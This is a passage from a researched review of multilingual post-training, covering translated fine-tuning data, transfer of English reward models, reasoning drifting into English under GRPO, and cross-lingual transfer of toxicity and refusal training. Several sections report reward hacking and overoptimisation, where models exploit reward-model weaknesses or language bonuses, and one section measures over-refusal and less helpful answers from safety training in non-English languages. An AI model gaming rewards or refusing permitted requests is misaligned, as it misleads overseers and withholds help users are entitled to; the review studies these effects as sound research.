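### A second language or a second copy

Adding a translated copy of the fine-tuning data exposes the model to a new language and also doubles the number of training examples. Dhaliwal and colleagues argue that translations isolate the effect of language because they contain no new problems. This rules out new content as the explanation, but the effect could still come from extra practice on the same problems.

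The table shows an example with 10,000 mathematics problems and one extra language, Spanish. It lists the possible training sets and the number of parameter updates each would produce in six passes, the study's maximum, using the study's batch size of 512 examples.

| Training set | English examples | Spanish examples | Distinct problems | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 117 |
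| Substitution | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 117 |
| Addition | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 234 |
| English control | 20,000 (two versions of each problem) | 0 | 10,000 | 234 |

If the substitution model beats the English-only model in Portuguese, the language mix must be responsible, because both models trained on the same problems for the same number of updates. If it does worse in English, the cause could be interference from Spanish or the loss of half the English examples. If the addition model does better in English, the cause could be Spanish or the extra 117 updates. Comparing it with the fourth set, in which the second version might be a paraphrase, would separate these two explanations. The study has no such control, and Dhaliwal and colleagues list comparisons with a fixed training budget as future work.

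The number of updates could matter here because the runs were short. In API calling, six passes over the English set are only about 35 updates, and adding the second language raises this to about 71. The team considers six passes enough for every model to stop improving, and it kept the best version from each run. But the experiments with repeated reasoning traces showed that a model can benefit from far more than six passes over a small set.

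The same problem affects the team's comparison of seen and unseen languages. Models trained on nine languages often did as well in a tenth as models trained on only English and that language, but the nine-language models had trained on 4.5 times as many examples. They were never significantly worse in well-resourced languages other than English, and they matched the bilingual models in 62.5% of cases in low-resource languages.

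Dhaliwal and colleagues also fitted a regression to all their results, and found that accuracy tends to be higher with more training languages, even when the test language is already one of them. The regression can't resolve the question either, because every added language increased the amount of data by the same proportion.

The substitution studies provide better evidence that language variety matters. Shaham and colleagues split the 12 languages into pairs and trained a model on each pair, with half the demonstrations in each language. These models generalised better to the remaining ten languages than models trained on the same number of demonstrations in one language. Kew and colleagues likewise found that a fixed number of non-English examples helped more when spread across several languages than when all were in one. Some of the 3.38-point and 1.6-point gains in other languages therefore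 probably come from language variety.

The gains in English have no such support. In the substitution studies, English performance stayed the same or got worse, though those studies also removed English examples. A developer who can translate a training set has good reason to do so whatever the mechanism, but showing that a second language improves English performance would require the missing control.

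### Models for many languages and for one

Cohere built Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model that Salamanca and colleagues describe in their report, for 70 languages from the start. The team balanced the languages in pretraining and, towards the end, included instruction-style data in all 70. For fine-tuning, they translated existing data into languages that lacked it and had larger models write many of the answers. English still has the largest share of the fine-tuning data. The table compares the general version with other small models. GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers, and the scores are percentages.

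| Model | Open-ended answers, 66 languages | Standard deviation between languages | Mathematics, 35 languages | Mathematics, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 86.9 | 6.2 | 52.8 | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6 | 24.9 | 55.4 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.3 | 30.2 | 60.9 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 81.1 | 18.3 | 62.5 | 20.9 |

Tiny Aya's main advantage is consistency across languages. Competing models do better at mathematics on average but fall much further behind in African languages. Tiny Aya also does worse than most of them on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. These results can't show how much the fine-tuning contributed, because the models differ in pretraining, size and nearly everything else.

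Covering so many languages doesn't seem to have made Tiny Aya confuse them. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) warns that broader language support increases the risk, but Tiny Aya had the highest LPR of the models tested on the open-ended questions, at 97.4%. Qwen3.5 4B did slightly better on harder prompts and on mathematics.

The regional versions are better evidence of what fine-tuning can do, since they share a base model. The team fine-tuned separate copies on data for particular regions and merged each one with the general version. Translation from English improved in every region. On ChrF, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, the gain was 5.5 points in South Asian languages and 1.7 in African ones. The benefit varied by task and was largest for translation.

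*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models built mainly for Polish. Six Polish institutions assembled 140 billion tokens of Polish text for pretraining, along with 77,000 instructions and 100,000 preference examples. The instruction set is about six times as large as InstructGPT's set of demonstrations.

The project grew out of an early evaluation of ChatGPT, in which some of the same researchers found that its Polish was uneven and its knowledge of Polish history and culture was shallow. Judging by the substitution studies, a modest number of Polish demonstrations might have improved how a model answers. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly in fine-tuning and may start inventing others, so demonstrations would have been a poor way to teach history. The pretraining corpus is likely to matter more for that kind of knowledge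 than the 77,000 instructions.

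## Do rewards and reinforcement learning in English carry over to other languages?

Rewards and reinforcement learning in English usually carry over to another language if the model learned that language well in pretraining. A reward model trained on English ratings can pick out good summaries in Russian or Turkish, and training a model on puzzles in one language improves its performance on puzzles in others. The benefit is smaller in languages such as Swahili. Reinforcement learning can also change the language a model reasons in, which explains much of the disagreement about the best training language.

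### Reusing an English reward model

Human judgements are scarce outside English, so the easiest way to use RLHF in another language is to reuse an English reward model. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reuse Your Rewards* with summaries in six languages. They trained one reward model per language, starting from a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters and using 7,700 to 14,000 human ratings of summaries as good or bad. An SFT model then generated 64 summaries of each document, and they kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

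PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, compared each pick with the SFT model's ordinary output. The table shows how often the pick won, so 50% means no improvement.

| Language of the summaries | Reward model trained on that language | English reward model | Reward model trained on translated English ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3% | 56.4% | 47.9% |
| Spanish | 62.4% | 66.1% | 63.3% |
| Russian | 63.6% | 70.7% | 64.9% |
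| Turkish | 60.4% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| Vietnamese | 58.0% | 63.1% | 53.1% |

The English reward model worked best in all five languages. It was trained on 14,031 ratings, while each of the others had fewer than 9,000. The extra data probably isn't the whole reason, because the reward models in the last column were trained on translations of the same ratings and did worse, though translation errors may have made them worse.

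Wu and colleagues suspect overoptimisation. A Spanish reward model may learn to favour Spanish words that happened to appear in good summaries, and choosing the best of 64 summaries then selects for those words. An English reward model is less likely to have learned this preference. The direct evidence is slight. A formula using only word counts explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores in its own language and 63% in other languages.

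A reward model's accuracy on existing human ratings was a poor guide to how well it picked summaries. The German reward model matched 71.0% of the human ratings of German summaries and the English one only 62.2%, but the English one picked better German summaries.

People also judged some of the results in English and Spanish, and preferred the optimised model in every combination, 52% to 71% of the time, whether its reward model was trained in the same language or another. With 100 to 250 judgements per combination, each figure is uncertain by 6 to 10 points, too much to show whether a native or a foreign reward model is better. All six languages also have plenty of pretraining text. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, report a similar advantage on a multilingual version of RewardBench, where English reward models beat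 those trained in the target language by 3 to 4% on average.

### Ranking and scoring answers across languages

English reward models work best in English. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated RewardBench into more than 20 languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and tested about 25 models. Ordinary language models prompted to act as judges scored 3% lower on average than in English. Scores fell by over 8% for dedicated reward models and for models trained with DPO and used as reward models.

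GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed between 81.9% and 85.2% in every translated language, while a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish. Among the ten best models, scores fell least on reasoning questions, by an average of 2.3 points, compared with about 6 for chat and safety. Some of the drop probably comes from the translations, since Gureja and colleagues found that better translations raised the scores.

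Training on more languages narrows the gap. *mR3* (2025) compares reward models trained only on English with multilingual successors. The English-only models did best on the English test but fell behind on the multilingual ones. The largest multilingual model (14B parameters) averaged 85.0% across the tests, 0.9 points above its 120B teacher model.

Small models used as judges can usually fail to give a valid verdict in a low-resource language. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a newer test in seven languages, reports that Phi-4-mini gave a valid verdict only 1.9% of the time in Yoruba, and Llama 3.1 8B 12.9% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge in every language except Urdu, where it was a close second.

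All these tests measure whether a model ranks two answers correctly, so they can miss a reward model that ranks two Hindi answers correctly but scores both higher than the same answers in English. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight reward models and judges the same content in 23 languages and found that languages with less web text generally received higher scores. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's share of web text and its average score was −0.81. Prompted judges gave Hindi and Hebrew up to half a point more on a five-point scale than Italian, French and Spanish.

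A reward bonus for answers in one language matters for reinforcement learning only if the model can change the language of its answers. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so if all eight answers to a prompt are in Hindi, the bonus they share cancels out. If only one of eight answers to an English prompt is in Hindi, only that answer gets the bonus, and training makes such switches more likely. Zhou and colleagues raise the possibility of this kind of reward hacking but don't test it.

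### Adding languages to preference training

Even with a single reward model, the languages of the other training data matter. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained Aya 23 8B, which had already gone through SFT in 23 languages. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two answers to each, one written directly in the language by a strong multilingual model and one machine-translated from an English model's answer. A Cohere reward model labelled the pairs.

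The team compared DPO on these pairs with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method. In RLOO, the model generated two new answers to each prompt and the same reward model scored them, so the dataset supplied only the prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' answers with the original Aya's on 200 prompts per language. The table gives wins minus losses, in percentage points, because many comparisons ended in a tie.

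| Training data | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | DPO, unseen languages | RLOO, unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 prompts in English | 2.7 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| 50,000 in five languages | 4.7 | 18.6 | 3.8 | 19.4 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 9.9 | 16.0 | – | – |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 11.2 | 16.4 | – | – |

Training on English data alone helped a little in every language. With RLOO, spreading the same number of prompts over five languages more than doubled the gain, and languages outside the training set benefited just as much. In SFT, too, training on a few languages was enough to improve many others.

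DPO gave most of its benefit only when the preference pairs covered all 23 languages, perhaps partly because of how the team built them. The reward model rejected the machine-translated answer 91% of the time, so the pairs taught the language model to avoid sounding translated. English pairs couldn't teach this because their answers needed no translation.

RLOO's margin in English rose from 9 points with 50,000 English prompts to 25 points with 10,000 English prompts and 40,000 in other languages. With 200 test prompts, each margin is uncertain by about 12 or 13 points, so the 16-point increase is also uncertain.

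The largest RLOO run got much worse after 115,000 prompts, half a pass over its 230,000. Dang and colleagues suggest overoptimisation, perhaps because more languages gave the model more weaknesses in the reward model to exploit. But the smaller runs ended after 100,000 prompts (two passes over 50,000), so they might also have got worse if they had continued.

The language of the prompt also matters when a preference pair mixes languages. *CroCo* (2026) describes DPO pairs whose preferred and rejected answers can be in different languages. Writing the prompt in the rejected answer's language, instead of the preferred one's, made results worse in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French. A mixed pair with this kind of prompt rewards the model for answering in a language the user didn't use.

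### Why reasoning drifts into English

In RLVR, the reward usually doesn't depend on the language in which the model reasons. As a result, training can lead a model to switch away from the problem's language, which *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls cross-lingual collapse. The paper used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models on school mathematics problems from GSM8K, translated into one language at a time. The table shows accuracy on translated test problems and the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the problem's language.

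| Model | Language | Accuracy before and after | Words in that language before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chinese | 62.0%, 69.4% | 95.5%, 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3%, 74.6% | 94.2%, 84.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8%, 70.9% | 82.9%, 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6%, 68.3% | 87.2%, 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8%, 39.7% | 98.8%, 99.3% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Chinese | 25.5%, 59.8% | 75.8%, 0.3% |

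OLMo 2, whose pretraining text was mainly English, switched to reasoning in English in all five languages tested. Llama and Qwen kept reasoning in Chinese and Japanese when tested in those languages, but were unpredictable in languages with less text. Llama switched to English in Ukrainian but not in Thai, while Qwen did the reverse. Large gains often came with a switch to English, although Llama improved almost as much in Thai while still reasoning mostly in Thai.

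GRPO's formula shows how the drift can start. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a Ukrainian problem, six in Ukrainian and two in English. Two of the Ukrainian answers are correct, and so are both English ones. Half are right, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. The English answers average 1 and the Ukrainian answers −0.33. The update makes English more likely, so the next batch contains more English answers, and the process repeats. In Llama's Ukrainian run, the drift happened between steps 100 and 250, as accuracy rose sharply.

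Training on harder problems moved Qwen further away from Korean. It still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, but the share fell to 14.5% when a harder set of problems was added. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, though the harder problems would probably have improved that score in any language.

The most direct remedy is a language reward, an extra reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt. In the Ukrainian run, it kept the reasoning in Ukrainian but reduced the gain in accuracy. Other remedies had a similar drawback. Lowering the sampling temperature during training from 1.0 to 0.8 made stray English attempts rarer and kept 81% of the words in Ukrainian, but reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 65.6%. Training on a mixture of Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English kept 80%, with an accuracy of 63.5%. Adding only Korean didn't prevent the switch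 to English.

### Nine models and eleven training languages

These experiments used a few small models, and the results varied between models. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison. They trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. Three were base models, and the other six had already been post-trained. Each run used one of eleven languages, from English and Chinese to Telugu and Swahili, or a mixture of all eleven.

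Programs generated the training problems, which covered 62 kinds of task in areas such as arithmetic, logic and geometry. Every task started at its easiest level and became harder once the model had solved more than 70% of its last 32 attempts. A run lasted 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, for a total of 32,000 prompts and 256,000 answers.

The reward can be written as

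$$R = c\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}f + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell\right)$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, $f$ measures whether the answer followed the required format, and $\ell$ measures whether the reasoning was in the desired language. Both $f$ and $\ell$ range from 0 to 1. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, regardless of its format or language. The desired language was English in some runs and the language of the prompt in others.

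In the languages used in training, both versions usually got models to reason in the intended language. Models rewarded for English reasoned in it 90.7% of the time, and models rewarded for the prompt's language used it 94.9% of the time. In unseen languages, models trained to reason in a single non-English language were inconsistent, using the training language for 51% of answers, the prompt's language for 35% and English for 9%.

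Reasoning in English gave slightly better results, with an average advantage on seen languages of 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The advantage was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. These averages probably understate the advantage in the hardest cases. A language reward can't work if the model never uses the language, so the team only tried rewarding a language that appeared in at least 2.5% of the model's initial answers. For most of the post-trained Qwen3 models and SmolLM3, this left only Chinese.

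### Spanish for French, but not for Swahili

Dobler and colleagues then tested every trained model in every language. The table shows some of the results for the runs that rewarded English reasoning. Each number is the nine models' average gain, in percentage points, on new examples of the training tasks.

| Training language | English test | French test | Chinese test | Telugu test | Swahili test |
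|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 20.5 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 21.9 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| French | 23.0 | 25.6 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 18.3 | 18.7 | 32.2 |
| All eleven | 23.8 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 22.6 | 20.7 |

Most of the improvement carries over. On French problems, training in Spanish scored only one point below training in French. Less carried over to Swahili, where training in Swahili itself raised the score by 32.2 points and training in Telugu, the next-best single language, raised it by 20.5. The mixture did barely better than Telugu, probably because only about 2,900 of its 32,000 prompts were in Swahili.

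Much of Swahili's advantage seems to come from learning how these particular tasks are worded in Swahili. On 30 kinds of task that the models hadn't seen in training, Swahili training raised the Swahili score by 7.4 points and Bengali training raised it by 6.6, so Swahili's lead over the next-best language shrank from 11.7 points to 0.8. A developer with a fixed set of tasks has good reason to train on them in Swahili, but there is only weak evidence that Swahili data improves reasoning in Swahili more generally.

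### Losses in other languages and tasks

Some models got much worse at things the training didn't cover. The table shows the average change in mathematics scores, in percentage points, across the eleven single-language runs, which again included a reward for reasoning in English. The easy problems are at about school level.

| Model | Easy problems, training language | Hard problems, training language | Hard problems, other languages |
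|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | +49.9 | +17.2 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | +0.9 | −14.1 | −18.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, post-trained | +1.0 | −15.7 | −20.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | +11.6 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| SmolLM3 3B, post-trained | +19.8 | +0.7 | −1.2 |

The post-trained Qwen3 8B fell from 38.7% to 24.6% on the hard problems, ending barely above the 21.3% that the base version reached after the same training. The 500 steps on fairly simple puzzles may have undone some of the model's earlier reasoning training. Training on English prompts mostly avoided the losses, and the mixture of eleven languages was less effective at preventing them.

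Other losses depended on the training language and the model. After training in Swahili or Telugu, the post-trained Qwen3 models did far worse on unseen tasks with a lot of English content, such as English word problems, but kept their performance in the training language. No other training language had this effect. When the team rewarded Gemma 3 1B for reasoning in Swahili, or Gemma 3 4B for reasoning in Bengali, the model's score on easy mathematics fell sharply. The scores rose when the team used the same prompts but rewarded reasoning in English. Rewarding the 1B model for reasoning in Bengali, or the 4B model for reasoning in Swahili, caused no such loss.

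Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration once, used the same training settings for all nine models, and included no KL penalty. Repeating the runs might remove some of the stranger results, and adding a penalty or tuning each model separately might reduce the performance losses. Scores on hard mathematics fell broadly in all three post-trained Qwen3 models, so that drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

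### Why German data seemed to work better

An earlier study, *Beyond English-Centric Training* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), concluded that German or Chinese training data works better than English, even for other languages. The researchers trained the Qwen2.5 3B base model with GRPO on translated mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on two multilingual tests, accuracy on the English part of MATH500, and how often the model answered German questions in German.

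| Training data | MGSM, ten languages | MATH500, six languages | MATH500, English only | German questions answered in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 62.7% | 55.7% | 62.7% | 96.2% |
| Chinese | 66.0% | 61.3% | 63.3% | 0% |
| German | 71.5% | 61.4% | 62.8% | 0% |
| German, with an instruction and a reward to use the question's language | – | 52.0% | – | 99.9% |

The last column suggests an explanation. The model trained on German had stopped reasoning in German, as in cross-lingual collapse, and its sample answer to a German question is almost entirely in English. Training on English did not push the other model to switch languages on German questions, so it kept answering them in German. So the comparison is largely between a model that reasons in English and one that reasons in the language of the question.

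The other results fit this explanation. On MATH500's English questions, where all three models reason in English, their scores are almost equal. When the team made the German-trained model reason in German, it scored below the English-trained one. So did the Chinese-trained model, with 53.7%, when an instruction alone made it answer in the question's language. Huang and colleagues also attribute part of the advantage to language switching, and suggest that German's complex grammar may contribute. Switching doesn't explain everything, since the German-trained model also led on MGSM's English questions, by 91.0% to 85.8%. With SmolLM3 as the base model, however, English training led on those questions, by 87.3% to 85.1%.

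*GRPO Beyond English* also included runs that rewarded English reasoning, which kept the language of reasoning nearly constant while the language of the prompts changed. In these runs, German training no longer had an advantage on unseen tasks. Gains averaged over all 14 test languages were 8.7 points after English training, 8.7 after German and 8.4 after Chinese.

The design of the reward may also explain why the two teams found such different costs for reasoning in the user's language. Huang and colleagues used

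$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell$$

with $c$ again for correctness and $\ell$ for language. Under this rule, a wrong answer in German earns 0.5, the same as a correct answer in English. A model can collect half the reward without solving anything. In Dobler and colleagues' version, the wrong German answer earns 0 and the correct English one at least 1, so accuracy always comes first. The average cost there was 1.3 to 4.1 points, compared with 9.4 points in the German run. The studies also differ in their models and tasks, and nobody has tried both rewards on the same model.

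### Translating the same problems

In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 1,000 English problems from MATH, then on the same problems plus translations. The reward included a term for answering in the right language, and the test prompts also asked for that language. Adding Russian raised average MATH500 accuracy across eleven languages from 54.2% to 57.9%. Adding more languages helped much less, and the team's fitted curve reaches only about 59.4% with eight languages.

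The study controls for the effect of extra data, which the SFT experiments with translated data did not. Training on 2,000 different English problems gave 55.8%, so extra data explains less than half of the 3.6-point gain from Russian. Russian versions of the same problems also worked better than different problems in Russian, even though different problems offer more variety. Bengali, German and Chinese gave similar results, so the choice of language mattered little.

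Most of the benefit depended on making the model answer in the user's language:

| Training data | Test prompt | Accuracy | Answers in the wrong language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | asks for the user's language | 54.2% | 0.5% |
| English and Russian | asks for the user's language | 57.9% | 0.2% |
| English | no language instruction | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| English and Russian | no language instruction | 58.4% | 0.4% |

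Without the instruction to answer in the user's language, the English-trained model usually answered in a different one and was only 0.6 points less accurate than the bilingual model. The gap grew to 3.7 points when both models had to use the user's language. Bilingual training made the model about as accurate in the user's language as the English-trained model was when it could switch languages.

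This also reconciles the result with *GRPO Beyond English*, where training on eleven languages had no general advantage on unseen tasks. The average gain was 8.5 points, compared with 8.7 from English alone, but those models did nearly all their reasoning in English. When a model is allowed to reason in English, English prompts are often enough. Training in at least one other language is more valuable when users need to follow the reasoning in their own language. Yang and colleagues found the largest gains in low-resource languages, where adding Russian raised average accuracy from 29.5% to 36.3%.

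## Do safety behaviour and values learned from English data carry over to other languages and cultures?

Safety training in English partly carries over. A model trained on English examples to avoid abusive language becomes less abusive in many other languages, but it refuses harmful requests less reliably in languages with little pretraining text. Even if a model refused the same requests in Hindi as in English, it could still reflect the values of the few dozen people who labelled its English data.

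### Toxic language

The most encouraging result for English-only training comes from Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO to train six base models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They gave the models prompts that tend to provoke abuse, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The table shows how often an automatic classifier labelled at least one of the 25 as toxic.

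| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the team trained only a small set of added weights in them. All six also became somewhat less fluent.

To find out why English data worked, the team looked inside mGPT. Each of its layers contains an MLP, a component that adds the following to $x$, the model's representation of the text so far:

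$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j g(u_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Each neuron $j$ has two vectors, $u_j$ and $v_j$. The product $u_j \cdot x$ measures how well the text matches the neuron's pattern, and $g$ converts the match into a strength. The vector $v_j$, multiplied by that strength, makes certain words more likely. Using English comments, the team identified 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promote toxic words. Several of them promote words for the same concept in many languages, and toxic prompts in many languages activate them. Manually reducing the activity of these 36 neurons cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO also reduced their activity in every language, so it was suppressing neurons that the languages share.

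If this is right, transfer should be weaker for languages that the model represents less like English. Li and colleagues measured how accurately mGPT's representations match sentences with their English translations, and this accuracy correlated with the drop in toxicity (0.73). Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least pretraining text of the 17 languages. The classifier doesn't cover low-resource languages, so the experiment can't show whether toxicity also falls in them.

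### Refusing harmful requests

Refusal requires a model to recognise what a user wants, and earlier studies found that refusal transfers less well. For example, *All Languages Matter* (2023) concluded that English safety training generalises to some extent but that other languages still need their own.

*The Language Barrier*, a 2024 study that used translated safety data, found that training in a high-resource language made answers less harmful, but training in a low-resource language made little or no difference.

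*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports a more controlled test in 12 European languages. The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 that answered most harmful requests, and used DPO to train them on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer, with 2,889 pairs per language. The table shows how often the models still gave harmful answers to 1,400 test requests per language. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

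| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English data alone prevented most harmful answers in every language, but the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests and 13.5% of the Slovak ones, compared with almost none in English.

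Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training is insufficient. The 70B model's results fit that conclusion, but the 8B model did better in the lower-resource languages when trained on English data than on all twelve languages. The twelve-language set is also twelve times as large as the English set, and no run used that many English pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of language coverage from that of data quantity. The six-language run is some evidence that coverage matters too. It used six times as much data as the English run, but the 70B model's failure rate in the lower-resource languages fell below 5% only when the data included those languages.

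One possible reason for the gap is that models prefer safe answers less strongly in some languages. *MPO* (2025) tested this preference on 100 English pairs of safe and unsafe answers and their translations. The margin between the safe and unsafe answers was much smaller in lower-resource languages, and unsafe answers were more common where the margin was smaller.

There is less evidence for most of the world's languages, which have far less text than any of the twelve in the European experiment. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey that found 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a review of nearly 300 publications that found a growing language gap in safety research, and a later synthesis that found much weaker safeguards in low-resource languages.

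Even the existing tests can mislead. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that these tests mostly check whether a model refuses, so they miss conversations where the model goes along with a user's dangerous assumption. Poor grammar can also distort the scores in languages the model barely knows.

### The cost to harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, therefore measured how much helpfulness safety training costs in each language. They took four large open models and compared each with a modified copy that no longer refused. Both versions answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, and GPT-5-mini picked the more helpful answer. The cost in language $L$, and the extra cost compared with English, are

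$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L) \qquad\qquad \text{MSC}_L = \text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

If the modified copy wins 45% of comparisons in English and 55% in Korean, the extra disadvantage in Korean is 10 percentage points. Because both versions share the model's weaker Korean, comparing them removes much of its effect.

The languages were Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In most cases, safety training had greater downsides in these languages than in English, and in many of them it also gave less protection from harmful answers. Protection in Chinese was nearly as strong as in English, but the downsides were still greater in most models. Qwen3 32B's safety training had small downsides in some languages only because it had little effect there.

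Refusals explained most of the loss in helpfulness on the hardest of the three sets of requests. On the other two, the normal model refused only slightly more often than its copy, and much of the loss came from answers with less practical detail or narrower coverage. A developer who chooses the share of safety examples by testing in English may therefore get a different balance between safety and helpfulness in Arabic. Each average covers only 300 requests per language and model, so it is uncertain by up to about 6 points, and small differences between languages may be due to chance.

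### Who labelled the data

Even if a model refused the same requests in every language, we would still not know whose judgements it had learned. OpenAI described the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's data as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the largest groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). About three-quarters of them were under 35.

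OpenAI's researchers shaped the judgements too. They wrote the labelling instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat, and selected contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' rankings.

The team tested whether its reward model had merely learned these contractors' tastes. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained the model on the choices of four groups and tested it on the fifth. It predicted choices with 69.6% accuracy for the group left out, compared with 72.4% for the people whose choices were in the training data.

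That small drop is weak evidence about other cultures. The people left out came from the same two vendors, had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the test measures differences between individuals in one pool. The separate contractors who also preferred InstructGPT had skipped the screening, but they came from the same vendors. A test of cultural differences would have to leave out whole countries and include enough questions on which countries disagree. Otherwise, average accuracy can stay high because most requests are for things like summaries and product ideas, even if people disagree sharply about the few that concern religion or family.

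### Dialects, languages and opinions

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families before and after post-training. Only one of the four final chat models was trained on human preferences, while the other three were trained on GPT-4's preferences.

The first test gave the models transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and another guesses it, and asked them to name the word. After SFT, one version of Mistral 7B improved by 29.3 percentage points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. However, the base models scored only 5% to 8% in every dialect, which left little room for a gap, so fine-tuning may have exposed a difference that was already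 there.

Fine-tuning meant for English often helped in other languages too, apparently by accident. Tülu 2's developers meant its SFT data to be English, but 13.1% of it was not. After training on this data, the model improved at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested and at finding answers in a passage in six of them. Tülu 2 got worse at finding answers in Bengali, which had just 71 examples in the data. Zephyr, whose SFT data was 99.9% English, got significantly worse at finding answers in six of the nine languages.

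Ryan and colleagues compared the models' answers to 245 opinion-survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion on the team's similarity scale. Afterwards, they were 3.5 points closer to American opinion. Its answers were already closer to American opinion than to Jordanian or Chinese opinion, and these gaps grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. The gaps for Germany and Australia did not change significantly. These shifts are small, but all the post-training procedures moved the models in the same direction.

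A reward model's preferences don't always carry over to the language model trained with it. One study used the Starling reward model to score answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking of 19 countries closely matched Americans' views in a 2017 poll (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the language model trained with Starling didn't show the same ranking. The researchers' explanation is that the preference-training prompts included no questions about countries, so the reward model couldn't influence those answers. The values a model learns therefore depend on the choice of prompts as well as the choice of labelers.

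### Asking more people

A natural remedy is to recruit a wider range of labelers. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. The researchers encouraged them to discuss their values and controversial subjects.

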